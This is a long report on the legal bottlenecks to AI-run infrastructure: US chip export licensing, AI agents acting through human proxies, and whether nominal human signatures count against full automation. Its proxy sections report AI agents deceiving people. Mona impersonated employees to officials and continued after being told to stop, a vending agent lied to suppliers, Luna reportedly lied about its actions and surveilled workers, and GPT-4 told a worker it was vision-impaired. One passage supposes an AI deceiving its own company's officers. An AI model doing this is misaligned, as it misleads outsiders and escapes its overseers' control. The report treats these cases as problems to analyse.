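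Only a person or company in the United States may apply for a license to export goods from the country, according to BIS's *§ 748.4 Basic guidance related to applying for a license*. The applicant must be the exporter, meaning the party with authority to decide whether the goods leave, or in some cases the foreign buyer's agent in the United States.

The application names every party to the transaction and describes the goods and what the buyer will do with them. According to the form's instructions, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the applicant also certifies that it has the required supporting documents on file. If any important statement is false, the license is void from the day BIS issued it.

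BIS then examines the goods, their intended use and the reliability of each party, and it can also consult intelligence reports. The applicant may never learn what those reports contain and so cannot respond to them, which limits how much a better application can help.

The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application. BIS's *Part 750* sets a time limit for each stage:

1. BIS has 9 days from registering the application to decide it or refer it to the other departments.
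2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. BIS treats silence as having no objection.
3. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides within 14 days.
4. A department that objects has 5 days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes within 11 days.
5. A department that still objects has another 5 days to appeal to a board that the Secretary of Commerce chairs, which also has 11 days to vote.
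6. The head of a dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to the President.

These periods add up to 90 days, the overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. AI could draft a department's recommendation in minutes, but only an official appointed by the President with the Senate's consent, or someone properly acting in that post, can make the first appeal to the senior committee, and only the head of the department can make later appeals.

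The review period for an export license application pauses while the applicant answers questions, officials check the foreign buyer, or another government gives assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. An AI system could answer the questions the same day but couldn't make a foreign ministry reply faster.

In fiscal year 2023, BIS processed about 38,000 license applications in an average of 38 days and denied 2% of them. The applications covered everything from machine tools to chemicals, so the average is a poor guide to how long a license for a sensitive shipment of AI chips would take. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at the bureau had left thousands of applications waiting, and one official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. The 90-day limit did little to protect those applicants, because the regulations do not automatically grant a license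 when the time runs out.

An approval can come with conditions, such as limits on who may use the chips, and BIS can revoke a license without notice. If BIS plans to deny an application, it must tell the applicant why, as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal within the Commerce Department. Federal law largely prevents courts from reviewing these decisions.

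### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

For years a Chinese company could rent computing power from chips it could not import. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that exemption.

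A supplier now needs a license to export advanced chips, or transfer them abroad, if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across linked data centers. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. About 760 H200s would therefore reach the threshold, and they need around one megawatt, about a thousandth of the power of the example site.

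The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Buyers with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. So the company could send chips to its own new site in Malaysia without a license, provided the site did not sell too much computing power to Chinese customers. If it later rented 800 H200s to a firm in Beijing, the change of use could require a license. The company would have to track how many chips each customer uses and who owns each customer, and AI could do this continuously.

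Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The review may take 90 days, not counting any pauses, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have an answer by the deadline.

Export policy can also depend heavily on people outside the licensing office. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, told Stan they knew of no precedent for this. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang.

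### The effect on Moonshot

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, normally has about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this to become a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Whoever exports or transfers the chips would normally apply for the export license, not Moonshot. Moonshot's own AI, however capable it became, could not file the application that affects how much computing power the company can rent.

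The estimate is a worst-case forecast from unnamed sources, made when the rule had been in force for only a week. It also measures the effect of losing computing power for as long as the government keeps refusing approval. Waiting 90 days for an approval would do much less damage. Still, the estimate is useful evidence because it quantifies how much a refusal could harm a leading developer.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, shows why the effect is hard to isolate. One of the newspaper's sources said the new rule could push its next flagship model into 2027, but the model was already late. The source blamed the delay partly on American companies' success in stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. Better design can also make up for some of the missing chips. In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches others with about three or four times as many parameters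 (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Refusing a license also leaves the computing power available for others to use. Data centers in Asia have started approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and the hourly price of a B300 fell by 7% in the weeks after the end of October, though other causes may have contributed to the fall. If the same chips go to other developers, the refusal slows Chinese companies more than it slows AI development worldwide.

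A license requirement delays a developer only as far as the government can enforce it, and enforcement is far from complete. The US government says that Moonshot obtained restricted Nvidia chips to train its Kimi K3 model (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which is more than the whole example site would use.

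### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with performance low enough to avoid the 2023 export limits. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a license. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell. In July the company announced that the government had promised to grant licenses, but the government issued none until August 8, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. Trump then confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales, and said he had first asked for 20%.

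The President's position changed during those four months, while the chip and its likely buyers stayed the same. A better application would have made little difference. Nvidia was one of the most valuable companies in the world and could pay for any lawyer or engineer it needed.

The Chinese government could also reject purchases. It discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

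The more powerful H200 followed a similar course. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. Five weeks later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the rules. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial, meaning it refused applications unless given a strong reason to approve them. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

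Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says the exports may provide no more than half the computing performance shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will screen remote users, and list users from China and several other countries. The rule's text in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States. The supply conditions favor a buyer like the company in the example, because Nvidia cannot lawfully put Chinese orders ahead of American ones if that would leave the American market short.

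AI could prepare nearly all of that paperwork. It could calculate the exporter's remaining allowance each day, screen lists of users and draft the certifications for an employee to check. The laboratory would still need to handle the chips, and the exporter would still be liable for mistakes. But these tasks matter only because the government decided to lift the presumption of denial, under which even a faultless application was likely to fail.

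Governments also negotiate over export rules, so the restrictions a firm faces can depend on talks about unrelated goods. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms that those companies owned. Less than two months later it suspended the change for a year. In exchange, China suspended new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic components need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

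| Act | Who must perform it | AI's possible share | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase contract | The company and supplier, with board approval for very large orders | Forecasting, comparing offers, drafting and much of the negotiation | Board approval can take a day; delivery took about a year under IREN's plan |
| Payment or credit | The company, with lenders, a guarantor or a customer that pays in advance | Financial modeling and loan documents | Varies with the buyer's finances |
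| Supplier's checks on the customer | The supplier | Most of the screening and tracing of owners; site visits are harder | Short for a well-known buyer; longer where ownership is unclear |
| Export license application, where needed | The exporter or an authorized agent | Nearly all of the preparation | Depends on how quickly the other parties supply information |
| Government review | BIS, with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State | Screening, technical analysis and drafting | 38 days on average in fiscal 2023; limit of 90 days, with pauses and past backlogs |
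| Response to a refusal | The applicant; officials at the Commerce Department decide | Drafting the response and appeal | Final 45 days after the notice, then 45 days in which to appeal |
| Change in export policy | The President and senior officials | Research and briefings | 4 months from the H20 restriction to the first licenses; no fixed limit |

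## Human proxies in practice

AI systems already run a few small businesses through people who act on their decisions. The best-known are a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, both owned by Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by giving them real money to manage. In each case an ordinary company signed the lease and employs the staff, so the AI system relies on that company's existing legal capacity. Agents without such a company have achieved much less, whether they hired strangers online or tried to form their own company.

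### Authority and liability

A proxy's power to commit a company, and the risk the proxy runs, depend on the role.

| Proxy | Power to bind the company | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who carries out an AI system's plan | Orders and agreements that fall within the job | The company, for contracts and most harm the employee does at work; the employee too, for their own wrongdoing |
| Officer who signs on an AI system's advice | Large contracts, up to limits the board sets | The company; the officer too, for false certifications and some violations they could have prevented |
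| Nominee who lends a name | Whatever the title carries | The company; the nominee too, for breaching the duties of the title |
| Worker hired for one task | Only what the task includes | Whoever hired the worker; the worker personally if nobody with legal capacity did |

Officers can't always avoid liability by knowing less. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse. He hadn't caused the problem, but he had the authority to fix it. The food law in that case did not require proof of intent. The Clean Air Act's criminal provisions also cover a "responsible corporate officer", though most of them require that the person acted knowingly. An officer who never reads an AI-written air-permit application might avoid a charge of knowingly making a false statement, but could hardly claim to have made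 the reasonable inquiry that the certification describes.

Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The statute refers to each expert as a "person", so an AI system's advice does not clearly qualify unless an employee adopts it as their own.

A nominee director owes the company the same duties as any other director, even if everyone involved expected the nominee to exercise no judgment. The IRS tells applicants not to name a nominee as the responsible party if the nominee's authority covers only the company's formation.

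A worker who takes a signing job from a stranger online has the least protection. Under the 2006 restatement of agency law, someone who signs a contract for an entity they know lacks legal capacity generally becomes a party to it. If an AI agent with no company behind it paid someone $50 to sign a warehouse lease in the agent's name, the signer could owe the rent.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs signed the café's lease and handed it to Mona, an AI agent that ran on Google's Gemini model at the time. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on a May 4, 2026 post by Andon Labs, Mona turned the lease into a prioritized task list that included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit on time. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two baristas. AP's *The barista is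 human* adds that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers. Most of this is based on the account of Andon Labs, whose business is showing what agents can do. Euronews (2026), for example, attributes the claim about permits to the company.

The café needed a permit from the Swedish police to put tables on the pavement. The police's online service did not require BankID, the electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals, so Mona could apply without a person (company post, quoted on Willison's blog, 2026). Mona's first application included a sketch it had generated without having seen the street outside. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

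Mona could not log in to services that did require BankID, so it had to rely on Andon Labs' staff. The difficulty of the task was at most a minor reason. Drawing an accurate plan of a street is harder than logging in to a website, and Mona managed that after more than one attempt.

A permit can also create physical duties for its holder. Trafikkontoret's *Villkor vid användning av offentlig plats för uteserveringar* (2021), which sets Stockholm's standard conditions for outdoor seating, requires the holder to clear snow and treat ice for two meters around the tables. An AI manager can order salt for this work but needs someone else to do it.

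The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website lists Vectorview AB as the company behind the café. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Under European food law, the business that sells food is mainly responsible for its safety, so the blame would fall first on the operating company. Karakaya also worried that a business without the right organization around its AI would overlook mistakes. Holding the company liable doesn't solve that problem, especially if the company deliberately stays out of daily decisions.

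Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, describes the company's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). That seems roughly right for the café's daily purchases. But an Andon Labs employee lives nearby and deals with the cash register and technical problems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The company, not the AI manager, also decided to change Mona's underlying model to GPT-5.5.

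Mona has been a poor manager. By June the café's 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) had shrunk to 18,486, although AP noted that much of the early spending went on setting up. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery when the driver had no way to get in. The café still makes fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, running the AI model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

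Andon Labs blamed the ordering mistakes on the limited amount of text the model could process at once, so it lost track of earlier orders. Newer models handle long tasks better, so the café's losses are a poor guide to how well an AI manager could do now. The need for a person with BankID is likely to last longer, because Swedish banks can issue one only to a person, however capable the model is.

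### The shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs had already tried a similar arrangement in the United States. It signed a three-year lease on a shop and let an AI agent called Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", as the company wrote on its blog (quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*). Luna had $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

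*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post published under the name of the agent Luna, describes how Luna divided decisions with its human "Board". Luna ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards and changed staff schedules without prior approval. It raised broken tools and strategic uncertainties with the Board. Even with permission, it could not create accounts on sites such as the discussion forum Hacker News. The post also claims that Luna could "technically" fire employees.

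When the shop did dismiss someone, people were involved at nearly every stage. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and issued warnings, but lost track of the policy. Andon Labs told it to search its memory to find it and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

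The Board did much more than sign. Andon Labs decided when to raise the question, pointed Luna to the relevant rule and could have rejected the answer. An outsider who saw only Luna's recommendation and the company's approval would have missed most of this. Anyone assessing a claim that an AI system made a decision and a human "just signed" therefore has to check who raised the question and who chose the information.

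Andon Labs has reason to keep that control. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects press reports that Luna lied about its actions, watched workers and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Because Andon Labs is the employer, those workers can bring a complaint against a company with assets and an address.

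### Strangers for hire

An AI system without a company could try to hire people directly. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes an early example. In a safety test, the model asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. Researchers helped with some of the practical steps. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the CAPTCHA without knowing who the customer was.

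RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, turned the idea into a marketplace. People list their skills, location and hourly rate, and AI agents can search the listings and book someone. Within weeks the site claimed hundreds of thousands of sign-ups, but registering is easy, so that number measures curiosity more than work. Wired reporter Reece Rogers offered his services that month, cut his rate to $5 an hour and earned nothing. One job he came across, delivering flowers to Anthropic's office, turned out to be publicity for an AI startup.

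The site listed signing among the tasks an agent could order, alongside errands and attending meetings. But the jobs reporters described were mostly errands and promotion, so the listing reflects the demand the founders imagined more than actual demand. Signing might lag behind because someone who signs a contract takes on a risk that may last for years, while a customer can check an errand such as a flower delivery from a photograph. The other side may also refuse a signature from someone it has never heard of.

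### Manfred's company in Ohio

An AI agent called Manfred filed to form its own company in Ohio. To form an LLC there, one or more "persons" must sign the articles of organization and pay $99, and a resident or business in the state must agree to receive legal papers on the company's behalf. Software can complete and submit the form, but Ohio's definition of a person covers individuals and organizations, so the agent still needs one of them to be the organizer.

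The tax form leads more directly to a human, because an application for a valid tax number for Manfred's company would have to name an individual as the responsible party. That individual is most likely whoever built or operates the agent. If so, that person could close the company or empty its bank account, and Manfred is more like a clerk who fills in the owner's paperwork than a founder. Even Delaware's draft AI company would keep an owner with that kind of control. If the form instead named someone who had no control, the company got its number through a false statement, which the IRS could penalize.

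Manfred's filing still shows that an agent can do much of the work of forming a company once a person agrees to take responsibility for it. This could save a lot of clerical work for a business that wants a separate LLC for each site.

### How proxies fail

Identity checks can stop an AI system, but they can also lead it to impersonate a person. According to PYMNTS, the AI system Mona emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After the company told it to stop, it used another employee's name. Neither employee had agreed to act as a proxy, but an official reading the emails could reasonably have believed that the named employee was vouching for their contents.

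Andon Labs had real employees who could have sent those emails, so the impersonation saved only a little time. The episode also shows that an instruction is weak protection. A company can protect itself better by restricting which accounts an agent may use and requiring a person to approve anything before it goes to a regulator.

A willing proxy can unknowingly pass on an AI system's false statements. In an earlier Andon Labs test with a vending machine, the agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal, according to AP. Under US contract law, a party that agrees to a contract because of an important false statement can usually cancel it, even if the other side's signatory believed the statement.

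AI systems also burden people who never agreed to deal with them. Willison objects to the time the police spent on Mona's sketch and to the emails marked "EMERGENCY" that Mona sent suppliers to change orders. He argues that a person should review any action that affects outsiders. Suppliers can charge a difficult customer more or drop it, but public offices generally have to process whatever arrives. Human applicants send bad sketches too, but someone who has spent a weekend on a drawing is unlikely to send fifty. An AI system can produce fifty in minutes, and each one takes an official just as long to read.

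A licensing dispute in London shows how much work AI-generated complaints can create for officials. While Westminster City Council was reviewing the license of the nightclub Heaven, it received a large number of these complaints and a petition. A committee had to hear evidence about whether the complainants existed before it discounted them. *Heaven nightclub*, a note from the London barristers' chambers 11KBW, reports that a local businessman had used AI to produce two of these emails, and that in April 2026 he admitted the offense of making a false statement. Nobody is known to have been convicted of this under the Licensing Act 2003 before. The law could punish him because he was a person using AI, but if an agent acted without instructions, officials might face the same work and have nobody to charge.

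The hardest failure to detect is when nobody involved understands what the company has agreed to. In a small office shop that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs in 2025, AI agents favored locking in a price for onions months ahead. An employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A proxy who signed whatever the agents produced would have missed this.

Other people can exploit the same weakness. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its whole stock. A supplier negotiating with an AI buyer has a much stronger incentive to find arguments that work on it. If the terms have become strange, a signatory who understands the deal may notice, but one who only lends a signature will pass them on.

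### Whether this would work for a gigawatt

The example data center would cost about a million times what Mona started with, and the other parties would investigate the buyer accordingly. Even alcohol licensing involves some of this scrutiny. Stockholm's city government has defended a rule that licensed premises must have a kitchen. Applicants who invest in one have to show their financing and business plan, which helps officials find unserious or criminal operators before licensing them.

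If an AI agent hired a stranger to sign the one-gigawatt service agreement, the stranger could pass an identity check using their real identity, but could not supply the financial backing that a utility requires. An agent backed by a rich company would not need to hire a stranger to sign.

The early steps are easier to take in secret. Developers often buy land through LLCs with unfamiliar names to stop sellers from raising the price. Google used the name Sharka LLC when it planned a data center in Midlothian, Texas. A landowner who gets the full price in cash may not care who the real buyer is, so an AI system with enough money and a willing nominee might be able to buy land. It would meet much closer scrutiny when it asked for the rezoning or power line it needed to make the land useful.

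An established AI company already has a president and a treasurer who can sign, a board that can approve the largest contracts, and a record with banks and suppliers. Its AI system could choose the site, negotiate the power contract and prepare the air-permit application, then send each document to the right officer. The company would not have to hide the system's role, since it may take advice from any source. The experiments with cafés and hired strangers therefore probably make the legal obstacle look larger than it is for the companies most likely to build at this scale.

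Those officers would still have to avoid a few shortcuts. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on electronic reporting, for instance, requires people who sign certain documents online to agree to protect their signing credentials. An official who gives an AI system the password so that it can certify reports overnight breaks that agreement. The official could comply by reading the report and signing it in the morning.

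A large company is still exposed to mistakes in reading contracts. An AI system might summarize a 300-page power contract in two pages and leave out the minimum payment. If the site's use then fell 350 megawatts below the minimum it had to pay for, an illustrative charge of $5 per kilowatt per month would cost the company $21 million a year for power it didn't use. The utility's lawyers would have read the contract closely but had no reason to object to a term that protected their client. A lender's lawyers might have pointed out the term, because the lender's money was also at risk. The company could ask a second AI system to check the summary, though two systems from the same developer may miss the same things.

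An AI system acting against its own company's wishes would find all this much harder. It would have to impersonate or deceive an officer, which can work for a single act. In 2024, criminals used a video call with fake senior colleagues to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million. Unlike a bank transfer, a power contract takes months to negotiate. During that time, the utility's staff would talk to the company's engineers, lawyers and treasurer, any of whom could ask why the company was buying a gigawatt of power that nobody had approved.

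## When a human signature counts against full automation

Suppose the company announces that its AI system developed the one-gigawatt site on its own. The system chose the land, designed the buildings and negotiated the power contract. But a director approved the spending, an engineer sealed the drawings and a vice-president certified the air-permit application. The announcement is true only if those three acts don't count against full automation, and a definition of full automation that doesn't mention them can be read either way.

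### Three scoring rules

The strictest rule for full automation allows no human act at all. The best argument for it is that a small gap in automation can hold back everything else. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts that AI might automate 99% of what scientific progress requires and still leave progress stuck on the remaining 1%. One of his examples is AI that can run experiments but can't get regulatory clearance for them. The rule is also easy to apply, because a single human signature is enough to rule out full automation. Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) describes a similar forecasting milestone, a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. She considers it plausible within five to ten years.

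However, under the strict rule, whether a system counts as full automation depends as much on the law as on the technology. The same system doing the same work could pass in a state that let AI manage companies and fail in Britain, where every company needs a human director. Karnofsky himself would tolerate a few human tasks if they were too limited to slow things down.

A second rule, based on who does the work, counts a process as fully automated even if a human signs off, provided the signer adds no judgment. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra suggested a related test, which asks how many people a population of AIs would need, and whether those people would need expertise or the AI could "just direct them around". The second rule is hard to apply from outside because the company holds the evidence of what its signers do, and it wants its claim to look good.

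The third rule leaves legal acts out of the claim. It suits forecasters who want to know what machines can do, because a director's signature is no evidence about whether software can design a substation. It also lets them compare results between countries with different company laws. But a legal act can include a lot of technical work. If an engineer spends two weeks checking structural drawings before sealing them, a claim that leaves out the seal may also leave out those two weeks of work.

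The second rule is the most informative if people can apply it reliably, which requires a way to tell nominal signatures from real ones.

### Checks for a nominal signature

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real human oversight. Overseers must know that they may override the system, have training that includes cases where it is wrong, have the relevant information when they decide, and be able to override the system without hurting their careers. Anyone who has to rule on a claim of automation could use these conditions as checks.

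| Check | What the judge would examine | Sign that the signature is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Information | What the signer had in front of them | Only the signature page or the AI system's own summary |
| Time | Hours worked and documents signed | Less time than it takes to read the documents |
| Power to refuse | Instructions, and what happened after past refusals | The company punishes refusal or simply finds another signer |
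| Refusals | Documents the signer rejected or changed, and known errors they caught | Obvious errors get through |
| Replacement | What would happen with a signer who read nothing | The same documents on the same dates |

A refusal rate does not show how well a signatory catches errors unless a judge also knows how many of the documents were bad. Suppose a vice-president approves 99 of every 100 documents and stops one that has a serious error. If that was the only bad document, she caught every serious error. If there were ten, she missed 90% of them. Planting a few known errors is the most direct check. Auditing a sample of approvals, which *Data Governance* recommends, is slower but can use documents the company has already signed.

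The replacement check works only if the imagined substitute signs without reading anything. Two careful engineers will usually agree about whether a beam is strong enough, so replacing one with the other usually won't change the decision, even though neither is a nominal signer.

The power to refuse should not by itself make a signature count as human work, since nearly everyone who signs a document could refuse. If the company would quickly find another signer, a refusal changes only whose name is on the document.

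### Robo-signing

American mortgage companies used nominal human signatures on a large scale long before language models could draft a contract. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes robo-signing as having a small number of people sign large numbers of affidavits and other documents for foreclosures. In these affidavits, which are sworn statements, the signers typically claimed personal knowledge of the facts.

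Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day (*Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan*, Maine District Court, 2010). At that rate, he had an average of 72 seconds per document in an eight-hour day. He estimated that an affidavit supporting a request for judgment took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours, though other kinds of document may have taken less time.

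Stephan checked the amounts owed against the company's computer records, and checked the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He didn't read the other paragraphs, inspect the exhibits or appear before the notary, and he agreed that he didn't know whether anything apart from the figures and dates was true. He had three days of training for the job and understood his practice to be company policy. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* quotes a Chase employee who relied instead on "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

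Judged by the five checks, Stephan's signature was nominal for most of each affidavit. By his own account, it was not quite nominal for the figures, because a signer who skipped comparing them might have let a wrong balance through. A judge may therefore have to assess the same signature separately for different parts of an affidavit.

Outside lawyers and GMAC staff had prepared the affidavits. A nominal signature shows only that the signer didn't make the decision, so the judge still has to trace who or what did.

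After Stephan's testimony became public, GMAC's parent company, Ally, halted evictions in 23 states, according to the ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments, reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general (HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012)). The settlement covered other abuses as well as unread signatures. About 750,000 borrowers would receive a total of $1.5 billion, or roughly $2,000 each, according to Kim's *Feds Announce $25B Foreclosure Abuse Deal* (2012).

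This case shows a practical problem with the second rule. A company that claims full automation wants its signatures to look nominal, but where the law requires a real check, a nominal signature is evidence of a violation. The vice-president who certified the air permit couldn't support the company's claim without admitting that he had made no reasonable inquiry. Public statements are therefore likely to understate nominal signing where it is illegal.

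### The SCHUFA ruling

European data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid this rule by having a person approve whatever the software recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a version of this arrangement that involved two companies.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had calculated her score, it gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said its business partners made the actual decisions.

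The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also saw a risk that the rules would be circumvented. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The case then went back to the German court to decide whether national law allowed such scoring, according to Michalsons, a South African law firm.

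By the same reasoning, an AI system's recommendation could be the real decision even though an officer signs the contract. The ruling is useful because the judges based their conclusion on how lenders used the scores, without examining whether any loan officer had been careless. It doesn't apply directly to the data center, since the right protects individuals and a power contract is between companies.

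Copying the court's test unchanged would also be a mistake. The court had a reason to define automated decisions broadly that a forecaster doesn't have, because a narrow definition would have left borrowers unprotected. Banks might also follow a score almost every time because they have checked that it predicts well, which is the ambiguity that planted errors are meant to resolve.

### How often people overrule AI advice

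Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on its coding tool, Claude Code, which can ask users for permission before it acts. Researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual.

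In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. A company will probably get more real review from its officers if it sends them one plan a week than if it sends them 50 forms a day.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how much people defer to a chatbot on reasoning puzzles. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time (Futurism's *Just Giving Up*).

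In the third experiment, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. An officer who could go to prison for a false certification has a much stronger incentive to catch errors, but may wait years to learn that a document was wrong.

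Expertise doesn't reliably prevent deference to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on an exercise that deserved either 8 or 2. When the 5 was too low, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the fair mark if they were told the 5 came from an AI system rather than a colleague. The 22% is a regression estimate, and the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the 5 was too high, its stated source made no significant difference.

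Other professionals resist AI advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so access to the predictions did not improve their performance on average. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, includes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and several studies that found frequent overrides. A signature counts against full automation when the signer can change the result, for better or worse. The radiologists' signatures would therefore count, even though their judgment made the AI's advice less useful.

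People can also approve things too readily without AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles in which the defendant usually hadn't responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although the researchers found six with defects that should have blocked a judgment.

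The same researchers then gave 66 law students up to ten minutes to review each of several such cases. Students who received AI recommendations with citations to the case files were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and 26% faster, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. The citations may have contributed to this result. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) found in an experiment with 752 people that showing them an AI system's reasoning made them trust it and agree with it more. For the information check, a judge should therefore look for whether the signer had access to the source documents, since a persuasive explanation can make a signer less critical.

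### The example site under each rule

The three rules give different answers for the example project.

| Human act | No human act allowed | Nominal acts allowed | Legal acts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual lends their name for the company's tax number | Counts against the claim | Ignored | Ignored |
| The director of a single-owner company approves spending unread | Counts against | Ignored | Ignored |
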